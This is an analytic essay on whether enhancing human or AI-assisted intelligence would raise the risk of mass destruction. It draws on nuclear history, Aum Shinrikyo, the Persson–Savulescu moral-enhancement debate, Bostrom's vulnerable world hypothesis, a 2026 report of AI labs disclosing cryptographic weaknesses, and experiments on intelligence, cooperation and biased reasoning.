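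The same physics produced nuclear power, which supplies about 9% of the world's electricity. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing coal and gas, or about 47,000 a year. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, a 1 in 21,000 chance of one each year would cancel that benefit. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because a country can have reactors without having bombs.

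### Intelligence or rivalry

Scientific ability did most to increase the power of each weapon. Bravo was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and weapons like it depended on an idea that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out in 1951 after years of failure. Rivalry between Washington and Moscow, rather than any scientific need, did most to raise the number of warheads to 70,300. When relations improved, the two governments got rid of most of them, although their physicists knew as much as ever.

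Rivalry also influenced the decision to build them at all. Many of the scientists had gone to Los Alamos because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was not close to having one, yet Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project for that reason. In October 1949 a committee chaired by Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, largely because the Soviet Union now had an atomic bomb.

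Rivalry and knowledge each make the other more dangerous. Without nuclear physics, the same two governments could have fought a terrible war but couldn't have destroyed most of the world's cities in an afternoon. A pessimist can therefore accept that states caused the arms race and still worry, because states will still be rivals when enhanced scientists give them something new to race for. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two such races already under way in AI, one between companies and one between the United States and China, and argues for arms control of the kind that followed the Cuban crisis.

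Greater intelligence can also change when people make a discovery. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and almost certainly split it, but they thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously. If Fermi had, governments could have started work on a bomb five years before the Second World War, with Hitler already in power. A little more insight in 1934 might have led to disaster, although nobody can say which country would have built a bomb first.

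### How much one case can prove

Anyone can support a general claim about science by choosing the right example. An optimist would choose smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Most of the work was delivering an old vaccine, but thinking helped there too. In Nigeria, William Foege and his colleagues found that they could stop outbreaks by vaccinating the people around each case instead of the whole population. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War, though the Soviet Union also secretly produced smallpox as a weapon.

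Synthetic fertiliser is a more mixed case. In 1909 Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser made from it now helps feed roughly half the world. The process also let Germany keep making explosives in the First World War after a naval blockade cut off its supply of natural nitrates. Haber also directed the first large chlorine gas attack, in 1915. Even so, the process has done far more good than harm.

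Nielsen lists other advances whose inventors meant well, including the pesticide DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Their harms were serious but built up slowly enough for governments to respond. He argues that a deep enough understanding of nature always has both good and harmful uses. Quantum mechanics, for instance, led to both computer chips and the bomb, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had the chips without the bomb.

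Even if most discoveries are beneficial, like fertiliser, and few resemble the bomb, one sufficiently bad discovery could outweigh all the others. The nuclear case is useful mainly as proof that discoveries this dangerous exist, and it doesn't show how common they are.

It isn't clear that nuclear weapons have done more harm than good so far. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds*, an opinion essay, credits them with preventing another world war and suggests that one fought without them might kill more than 90 million people. If they have prevented exactly one such war since 1945, they have saved about 1.1 million lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the weapons save lives on average only if the yearly chance of such a war is below about 1 in 900.

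Eighty-one years without nuclear war can't show which side of that line the world is on. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 1 in 900, the probability of getting through 81 years without one would be 91%, compared with 44% if the chance were 1 in 100. The peaceful record therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one. It also doesn't show that the weapons kept the peace, since trade, alliances and the memory of two world wars may also have kept it.

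Another problem is that people can only look back on histories that somebody survived. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would have left billions of survivors, so the absence of one is evidence about how likely one was. The absence of a war that killed everyone is much harder to interpret, since no one could observe anything else. Near-misses avoid part of this problem because they leave witnesses, but governments keep many of them secret, and historians have to guess how close each one came to war.

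### The cryptography warning of December 2026

A recent discovery is a useful comparison to the nuclear case. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Much of this cryptography depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve without a secret key. A weakness might let someone solve them with less work than expected.

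The companies told the US government before they told the public. They withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. They also said that in the first half of 2027 they would move their own systems to newer "post-quantum" standards, which don't share the weaknesses and are meant to resist quantum computers. Szilard had asked for similar secrecy in 1939, but he had no way to make rival laboratories agree.

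The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to speed up their own switch to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. The centre's technology chief didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

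The warning still caused confusion. Two days before the NSA's advice, Anthropic had published a different and so far impractical attack on some of the post-quantum standards, and many people couldn't tell the two discoveries apart. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which cryptocurrencies fell sharply and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. A warning detailed enough to end the confusion might also have helped attackers.

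It is less clear whether anyone held back from the research itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, partly because it feared China could steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

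Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. In Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she argues that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Her company sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument, since a third could do the same. However, Szilard reasoned in much the same way about Germany, which never came close to building a bomb.

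Goldwasser's case is stronger than Szilard's because finding a weakness first lets defenders replace the cryptography, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos had no defence to offer against their bomb. The companies also had good reason to be careful, since they depend on the same cryptography as everyone else. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum protection, and US federal agencies have until 2030 to finish their switch. But upgrading now won't protect the years of older messages that a spy agency may have stored in the hope of reading them one day.

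## Whether enhancement would put mass destruction within more people's reach

Enhancement would probably put mass destruction within more people's reach, mostly by speeding up discoveries that make weapons easier to build. Whether the world became more dangerous overall would depend on how fast defences improved, which nobody can predict. Some philosophers hope to offset the danger by making people morally better through drugs or genetics, but nobody has shown that such a treatment would stop a would-be mass murderer.

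### Persson and Savulescu's argument

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave the best-known argument that making people more intelligent could be dangerous. They wrote of "cognitive enhancement", a term that covers memory and attention as well as intelligence. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their own summary, which makes five claims:

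1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even single people become able to harm millions. Enhancement would speed this up.
3. Among billions of people, a few are bound to want to do it.
4. A moral enhancement strong enough to prevent this isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and enhancement adds to the problem until moral enhancement works.

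They used "moral enhancement" to mean strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice. They thought that research on it was urgent and that a safe and effective version should be compulsory, because the people who most need it would be the least likely to volunteer.

Harris calls the first claim false. Persson and Savulescu had supported it with the Virginia Tech shootings of 2007, in which a student killed 32 people within minutes, saying that hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save 32 lives so quickly. Harris answered with Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people. Vaccines are a better example, because a vaccine can keep saving lives every year after scientists develop it.

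Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that such chances are rare. Anyone who drives through a city could kill several people on any day, but could save that many only if their lives happened to be in danger and the driver was able to help. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card.

It is easier to do great harm than an equal amount of good, but that doesn't mean people do it more often. The world has more than a billion cars, and drivers very rarely aim them at crowds, while doctors and nurses save lives every day. The difference in ease matters most when nobody can reverse the harm. Persson and Savulescu call the extreme case "ultimate harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody could do an equal amount of good, since no rescue guarantees that life will continue forever. People's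 usual restraint offers little reassurance against ultimate harm, because one exception would be enough to cause it.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could and couldn't do

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult led by Shoko Asahara, is the most useful test of the second and third claims. It had thousands of members, plenty of money and several recruits with training in chemistry, biology or medicine. Nielsen (2024) writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the cult tried to develop or acquire weapons that could kill nearly everyone.

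The cult's chemists made the nerve gas sarin. In June 1994 members released it in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on Tokyo subway trains, injuring thousands and killing 14, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2020. The cult also tried several times to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but as far as anyone knows those attacks killed nobody. Its anthrax turned out to be a nearly harmless strain used in vaccines.

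Aum clearly supports the third claim, since educated people wanted mass death and built laboratories to cause it. It gives weaker support to the second. The cult had far more money and staff than a lone attacker would have, but its two sarin attacks killed 22 people, fewer than one student with two handguns killed at Virginia Tech.

The cult's lack of ability probably saved lives, since better biologists would likely have noticed what was wrong with its anthrax. But ability wasn't the only obstacle. Secrecy limited the work to a few trusted members, and the cult made the Tokyo sarin in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

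Nielsen thinks it is probably far easier to develop such weapons today. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, go further and say that a single person could make a biological weapon of mass destruction. They cite an Australian experiment that made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, kill almost every infected mouse. The result is alarming because the scientists weren't trying to make the virus deadlier. But they were professionals with a proper laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show that an amateur could do the same, or that a similar change would have the same effect on a human disease.

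### How risk grows with the number of capable people

Suppose each person able to build a weapon of mass destruction has a one-in-a-million chance each year, an invented figure, of trying to use one and succeeding. If *n* such people act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| People able to do it | Risk in one year | Risk over 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
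| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |

Enhancement could make more people capable of mass destruction in two ways. It could raise more people to the level of ability that a weapon requires, or speed up science that lowers that level.

The second effect could be much larger. Suppose a weapon takes an IQ of 145 and special training, and 1,000 people have both. If everyone gained 10 points, about seven times as many people would qualify, and the yearly risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.7%. Selecting every American IVF baby would add less than 5% to the number, which would leave the risk at about 0.1%. But if a discovery allowed trained people with an IQ of 115 to build the weapon, the number would rise nearly 120-fold and the yearly risk would reach 11%, although nobody had become more intelligent. (This assumes that training is equally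 common at both levels.)

The danger from enhancement therefore depends heavily on how much it speeds up science. Embryo selection in its present form would hardly speed up science. AI is already speeding it up, so the second claim now applies more to AI than to anything done to human brains.

The one-in-a-million figure affects the result as much as the number of people does, and nobody has measured it. It could mean, for example, that 1 capable person in 10,000 makes an attempt each year and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. The figure would also change as more people became capable. Many of the people who could build such weapons today work in laboratories that check their staff, and a million people with the same ability would not all have passed such checks. But if more intelligent people are also more cooperative, enhancement would lower the figure. It would be lower still for a weapon that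 takes a team, because the organizer would have to recruit helpers without any of them going to the police.

Whether people act independently matters mostly when many of them have the ability. Suppose people attempt mass murder only during crises, which come one year in ten, and each capable person's chance in a crisis year is ten in a million. Each person's long-run average is still one in a million per year. With a million capable people, the average yearly risk of at least one attack is 10%, instead of the 63% it would be if they acted independently, because the attacks cluster in crisis years. With 1,000 capable people, the risk is about 0.1% in both cases.

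The table also assumes that defences never improve. If vaccines, detectors and police stopped 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, a million capable people would pose a yearly risk of 1%, the same as 10,000 would without them. To keep a small risk constant, defenders would have to halve the share of attacks that get through each time the number of capable people doubled.

Nielsen makes a similar point about what he calls "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group of ordinary people do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects people to find some eventually. Whether a discovery counts as one depends partly on what defences already exist. For example, a germ that would devastate one population may hardly affect another that is already immune. But some recipes might work against any defence, and the only protection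 from those would be not to discover them.

### Intelligence as a defence

Harris thinks greater intelligence is humanity's best hope of defending itself. Enhanced scientists might develop a vaccine against an engineered disease or find a way to deflect an asteroid, neither of which kindness alone could do. He also borrows a warning from the astronomer Martin Rees that a global village will have its village idiots. A careless person with a powerful tool could cause a disaster without meaning any harm, and moral enhancement wouldn't help much with that, but greater intelligence might. Persson and Savulescu agree that carelessness is dangerous. They say moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, but don't claim it would be enough.

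Harris understood Persson and Savulescu to want cognitive enhancement delayed until moral enhancement was ready. He also objected that, during the delay, people would die every day of causes that faster science might have prevented.

He had some grounds for reading them this way. Their 2008 paper said there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future, though it also granted that there were reasons in favour and left the balance open. Persson and Savulescu clarified their view in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, saying that recommending a hold on cognitive enhancement would "hardly be coherent" because scientists might need it to find a means of moral enhancement in time. They want both kinds of enhancement, with some of the research going into morality. They still speculated that technological progress had been for the worse overall since people gained the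 means of ultimate harm in the mid-twentieth century, and would be until people could handle those means responsibly.

Elizabeth Fenton's *The perils of failing to enhance* raised the same difficulty in 2010. She argued that if moral enhancement requires much new science, slowing science to stay safe also slows moral enhancement, the proposed remedy. Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and said it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton replied that the gain looks small only to people who already live well, and could be very large for someone with a serious disease or a failing harvest.

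She added that refusing enhancement is also risky. She thought more able scientists, economists and politicians might solve climate change, for example. Even someone who cares only about human survival should want better science if it reduces the danger from natural disasters and disease by more than it increases the danger from weapons. Climate change is an awkward example, though, because much of the difficulty is that people don't want to pay for solutions they already have, which is the kind of failing Persson and Savulescu hope to cure.

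Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *The turn for ultimate harm*, answered that science has already put humanity in a perilous position, and that escaping it might require biomedical techniques. This argument supports studying moral enhancement but gives no reason to hold back intelligence. Since 2011, the two sides have differed mainly over how much to expect from moral enhancement and from greater intelligence.

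### Whether intelligence and morality come apart

Harris also argues that much of moral improvement consists of better thinking. He says racism, for instance, rests largely on false beliefs, and he credits education, law and public disapproval with greatly reducing it over the past century. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but they point to the massacres in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as evidence that hostility to outsiders persists despite it. They also cite Harris's admission that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, and argue that someone who already knows what is right won't gain much from understanding it better.

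J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon make a more abstract objection in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, arguing that nobody can aim at cognitive or moral enhancement without aiming partly at the other. They define cognitive enhancement as aiming at a flourishing mind, which needs more than facts. Their example is Derek, who memorizes sports statistics until his relationships collapse and he can't make everyday decisions. He knows more than most people, but his mind isn't flourishing because he lacks wisdom. Wisdom includes knowing how to live well, which they regard as both a cognitive and a moral good. On this view, real cognitive enhancement would bring some moral improvement with it, and so would be less risky than Persson and Savulescu suppose.

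This works as a definition but does little to reduce the danger. An embryo test that predicts IQ scores, or a drug that improves memory, doesn't necessarily make anyone wise. Refusing to call these cognitive enhancements wouldn't make a poisoner with a better memory any less dangerous. Carter and Gordon themselves agree with Persson and Savulescu that knowing the right thing to do doesn't guarantee doing it.

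Aum is a problem for both sides. Asahara taught that killing people could secure them a better rebirth, so some of the murderers may have believed they were helping their victims. Harris might have hoped that their scientific education would protect them from that belief, but it didn't. A stronger wish to help others might not have stopped them either. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that moral enhancement could make some kinds of malicious people more dangerous and others less so.

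### The evidence for moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu have never claimed to have a working treatment. They call the research "still in its infancy" and say it is too early to judge its prospects. They think a treatment is possible in principle because altruism and a sense of justice seem to be partly biological. For example, identical twins tend to resemble each other in these traits, and women are more altruistic than men on average, though upbringing might explain some of that. Even a strong biological influence doesn't mean that a drug will work, since genes influence intelligence considerably but drugs do little to improve it.

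Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between parents and children and between partners, is the most studied candidate. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* reports a placebo-controlled trial with 180 adults. Those who took oxytocin as a nasal spray reported more guilt and shame about scenes of intentional harm and were less willing to approve of harming someone for a greater good.

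The trial measured what people felt and said about imaginary cases, which may differ from what they would do. It is also unclear whether the change was an improvement. People who took oxytocin became less willing to harm someone, even to save others. Persson and Savulescu lean towards judging actions by their consequences, so by their own standard the hormone may have made people's moral judgments worse.

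Oxytocin may also make people kinder mainly to their own group. Persson and Savulescu describe experiments in which people who took it were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several if that person belonged to a different race. This is a serious drawback for a treatment meant to prevent war and terrorism, since many attackers already feel intense loyalty to their own side.

The genetic evidence is thinner. *Moral judgment and hormones*, a systematic review, includes a 2016 study that tested 25 variants of the oxytocin receptor gene and found one linked to moral judgement. With so many variants, there was about a 40% chance that at least one would show a link that strong by luck, but the link appeared again in a second group. It explained only about 2% of the differences in how people answered moral dilemmas, and those answers are a poor guide to whether people behave well.

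Biological treatment can reduce some harmful behaviour. Persson and Savulescu cite drugs that lower the sex drive of men who are attracted to children, and say that no form of cognitive enhancement works as well. But these drugs suppress one drive, usually in people whom doctors or courts have already identified. Nobody knows in advance who will want to start an epidemic, or which drive to suppress in them.

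Researchers have since become interested in psychedelic drugs. In *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), including Savulescu and Emma Gordon, set out a plan to survey the ethical arguments for and against using these drugs to improve morality. The survey concerns arguments, so it won't show whether the drugs work.

### Who would take it

Even a treatment that worked would prevent few catastrophes if dangerous people refused it, which is why Persson and Savulescu in 2008 wanted to make it compulsory. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (Gibson, 2020), they have since moved away from that position, though in 2017 they still thought imposing it without consent, especially on children, could be justified.

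Gibson suggests that it might be enough for part of the population to volunteer for treatment, because behaviour can spread like an infection, and vaccinating enough people protects the rest. If each corrupt official would otherwise corrupt two colleagues, treating just over half of all officials would make corruption die out. This could help with everyday wrongdoing, but the argument is less convincing for mass murder, because a single attacker can act without influencing anyone else. If 90% of people took a perfect treatment, and dangerous people were as willing to take it as everyone else, the risk would fall by about 90%. If all the dangerous people were in the other 10%, the risk would fall only to the extent that treated neighbours dissuaded or reported them.

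Harris's deepest objection is that the treatment would take away the freedom to do wrong, and he thinks doing right has no merit without that freedom. Persson and Savulescu reply that if free choices can have causes, a treated person who reliably does right is as free as a naturally good person, and if free choices have no sufficient cause, the treatment can't fully control them. This reply is reasonable for someone who chooses the treatment, but it doesn't address the power of whoever imposes it. In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would be unfree merely because others held that power over them, and that any technology for shaping behaviour is much more likely to serve bad ends than good ones. Russell similarly predicted in 1924 that physiologists would be more likely to inject recruits to make them ferocious than to inject rulers to make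 them kind.

In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Emma Gordon and Viola Ragonese propose a policy with two stages. In the first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would get new cognitive enhancements, after psychological screening. The second would begin once these researchers had developed a safe and effective moral enhancement. Anyone could then have cognitive enhancement if they first volunteered for moral enhancement.

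Gordon and Ragonese acknowledge that one of the researchers could be malicious, but reply that people who want to destroy humanity are far rarer in a small, screened group than in the whole population. The earlier arithmetic supports this. If 1,000 researchers each posed a one-in-a-million yearly risk, the total would be 0.1% a year, and screening out nine in ten of the dangerous ones would cut it to 0.01%. They answer the worry that the enhancements might leak to the public by arguing that going without moral enhancement is even riskier.

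Screening appears to have failed before, however. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had spent years developing anthrax vaccines for the US Army. Ivins died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a researcher already trusted to work with anthrax.

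The first stage also needs an enhancement that works on adults and that governments can restrict. Drugs have too little effect, and embryo selection takes a generation. AI could help the researchers now, but everyone else can use it too. The second stage would fail in any country that offered cognitive enhancement without the condition, and ambitious parents could travel there.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

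In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom looks for safety in changing governments rather than people's characters. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

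Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If governments ban nuclear physics, some physicists will work out the reason. Within a few years, people start destroying cities. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom puts this down to luck.

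The hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
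- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

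If it is true, the general remedy would be far stronger global governance and, against weapons that individuals could make, real-time surveillance of everyone. Partial policing wouldn't be enough. If 100 million people could make Bostrom's simple bomb and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, about 100 would succeed every year. To cut the yearly risk of even one success to 0.1%, the police would have to stop all but one attack in 100,000.

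The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks there are gentler measures to take first. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects to treating invention as a random draw. He wants researchers to map possible technologies, find the dangerous ones and leave them alone, much as a good mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. But mechanics learn that from thousands of broken cars, and researchers have no comparable record of civilizations to study. A map of the most dangerous inventions would also be useful to someone like Asahara, which brings back Szilard's problem with secrecy.

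Ćirković makes a better point, which is that oppressive governments increase the number of people who would use such weapons. His example is from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. On this view, mass surveillance could create some of the attackers it was meant to catch. A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, and the effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of surveillance. If surveillance stopped 90% of attacks but doubled the number of people who attempted them, successful attacks would still fall by 80%.

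A greater danger is that the government doing the watching could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Enhanced people could be as useful to such a government as to its opponents. Some of Bostrom's narrower proposals avoid most of this danger. Governments could license risky biological work, check the staff of certain laboratories, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. These measures would make it harder to attack with an engineered disease, without anyone having to watch the whole population. They would do nothing against a weapon that people could make from glass, metal and a battery.

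## Whether more intelligent people are wiser and more cooperative

Greater intelligence probably makes people somewhat better at cooperating when they benefit from it, and better at interpreting evidence. It does little to make them fairer to the other side of an argument, and it doesn't reliably lead them to work on the most important problems. Enhancement would therefore offset some of the danger it creates, but probably not most of it.

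In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen illustrates the worry with an imagined three-year-old who suddenly becomes as strong as an adult. The result would be disastrous if the child gained only the strength, but little harm would follow if the child also gained an adult's self-control. Benson-Tilsen counts wisdom and good judgement as parts of intelligence in principle, but concedes that in practice enhancement would raise whatever people can measure, which mostly means IQ.

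People might have to become much wiser to cancel the added danger. In the earlier example of a weapon that takes an IQ of 145 to build, a 10-point gain for everyone raised the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.7%. Each person able to build the weapon would have to become one-seventh as dangerous to cancel that rise. If each became only half as dangerous, the yearly risk would still reach 0.35%.

### A game that rewards patience

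The best experimental evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate comes from *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016). Students at the University of Warwick took an intelligence test on their first day in the laboratory and played a game for money on their second, with high and low scorers in separate sessions. Almost none of them guessed how the researchers had sorted them.

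In one version, they played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows how many points a player earned each round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so a match lasted four rounds on average. A player who defected against a cooperative partner earned 2 extra points in that round. But if the partner then defected for the rest of the match, the player earned 23 fewer points a round for another three rounds on average, or 69 fewer in total.

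Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first round. The rate then rose to between 80 and 90% among the high scorers but stayed at about 40% among the low scorers. As far as the researchers could tell, the high scorers weren't nicer people to begin with. Besides starting out alike, the two groups gave similar answers afterwards about whether cooperating felt right.

The groups' cooperation rates diverged mainly because low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, taking the 2 points and losing the partner's trust. Small differences in how often players defect add up over repeated rounds. To use invented numbers, if each player defects 2% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, a pair has an 89% chance of cooperating for three more rounds. At 10%, the chance is 53%. Proto and colleagues also tried a game in which breaking an agreement brought no immediate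 gain, and the two groups cooperated equally well.

High scorers' cooperation depended on how long the game was likely to last. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. This may be because cooperating in a shorter game is worthwhile only if more partners cooperate too. If every partner either always defects or cooperates until betrayed, the share of cooperative partners needed for cooperating until betrayed to beat constant defection is 16% in the longer game and 38% in the shorter one.

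The experiment is therefore only partly reassuring. Trade agreements and arms-control treaties resemble the longer game, because governments expect to deal with each other for decades and can punish cheating, but a war that one side could win by striking first resembles the shorter one. Skill at cooperating is also useful to people with bad aims, such as a team building a weapon in secret.

In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, players cooperated about as much as high scorers did on their own, and the low scorers' earnings rose until they nearly matched their partners'. Proto and colleagues think the high scorers may have taught the others, partly by punishing defection consistently. But those players didn't know each other's scores. In a follow-up paper, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that revealing players'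 intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers had less trust in less able partners. Enhanced people might have the same problem if their neighbours knew about their enhancement.

### Patience and violence outside the laboratory

More intelligent people also tend to be more patient. In 2008 Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray pooled 24 studies and found a correlation of about 0.23 between intelligence and willingness to wait for a larger reward. Even if intelligence causes all of that correlation, an average person who gained 50 IQ points would become more intelligent than 99.96% of people but more patient than only 78%.

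Intelligence may not be the only reason more intelligent people are more willing to wait for a larger reward. They also tend to earn more, and people with savings can wait more easily. Some people may choose the smaller reward because they miscalculate how much better the larger one is, not because they are impatient.

Violence shows a similar pattern. In 2012 Thomas Frisell and colleagues compared the test scores of about 700,000 Swedish men at age 18 with their criminal records. Men with lower scores were more likely to have been convicted of a violent crime, even after the researchers allowed for their parents' social position. But the link was only about half as strong between full brothers, so much of it probably reflects something brothers share, such as their upbringing. Some of the link may also arise because low scorers are easier to catch.

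Ordinary assaults are a poor guide to planned mass murder. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily overrepresented among violent Islamist extremists from Muslim countries. If greater intelligence reduced assaults but left the number of capable terrorists the same, it would do little to reduce the danger of mass murder.

Some economists expect intelligence to benefit whole societies more than individuals. The essay *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* cites Garett Jones, who argues that IQ only modestly predicts a person's income, while a country's average IQ strongly predicts how well the country does, because intelligent people benefit their neighbours. The cooperation experiment is a plausible example of how that could happen. But rich countries also have better schools, food and health care, which raise test scores, so comparisons between countries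 can't show how much intelligence contributed to their success.

### Evidence that favours the other side

Better reasoning could make political conflict worse if people used it mainly to defend what their own side believes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). They first measured numeracy, which is skill with numbers and the habit of using that skill. Numeracy overlaps with intelligence but isn't the same thing.

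Some participants then saw invented results for a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used it, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 (84%) of the 128 who didn't. The cream did worse than no cream, but at a glance it seems to work because 223 is the largest number in the table. In other versions, the same numbers were presented as results for cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the labels so that the ban appeared to cut crime in some versions and raise it in others.

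More numerate people did much better on the question about skin cream. On the question about guns, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate ones. If this held in general, enhancing everyone's intelligence would make people more divided about the questions that a dangerous technology raises.

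This result hasn't held up well. One independent team repeated it in Australia, but six others failed to and three found mixed results. The failures include Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*. The original researchers replied that the failures might come from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, therefore gave the same numbers to 2,355 people from a representative American panel that one of the original researchers had accepted as suitable. Their study covered five issues, including guns, immigration and taxes.

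More numerate people were more accurate whichever side the data favoured, but people at every level of numeracy were about 9 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. Suppose people of average numeracy read such a table correctly 55% of the time when they like the answer and 46% when they don't, and very numerate people 80% and 71%. Very numerate people in both parties would be closer to the truth, but the gap between them would be just as wide. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* similarly found that more numerate people made smaller errors overall but leaned just as far towards their existing views.

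Keith Stanovich and his colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by other methods. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, they report that bias towards one's own side has very little relation to intelligence. In one experiment they told American students about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle, and 78% wanted to ban it from sale in the United States. Other students read that Germany was thinking of banning an equally dangerous American car, and only 51% supported the ban. Students above the median in intelligence showed as much bias as those below it.

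Most of these participants were university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, and this narrow range can hide a real link between intelligence and bias. But the bias was no smaller among the more able students on any of the 15 policy questions examined.

More intelligent people do better when an experimenter tells them to set their opinions aside. They seem able to reason fairly but no more likely than others to notice when they should. This problem is easier to correct than a fixed character flaw would be, because a court, a journal or a safety committee can give the same instruction.

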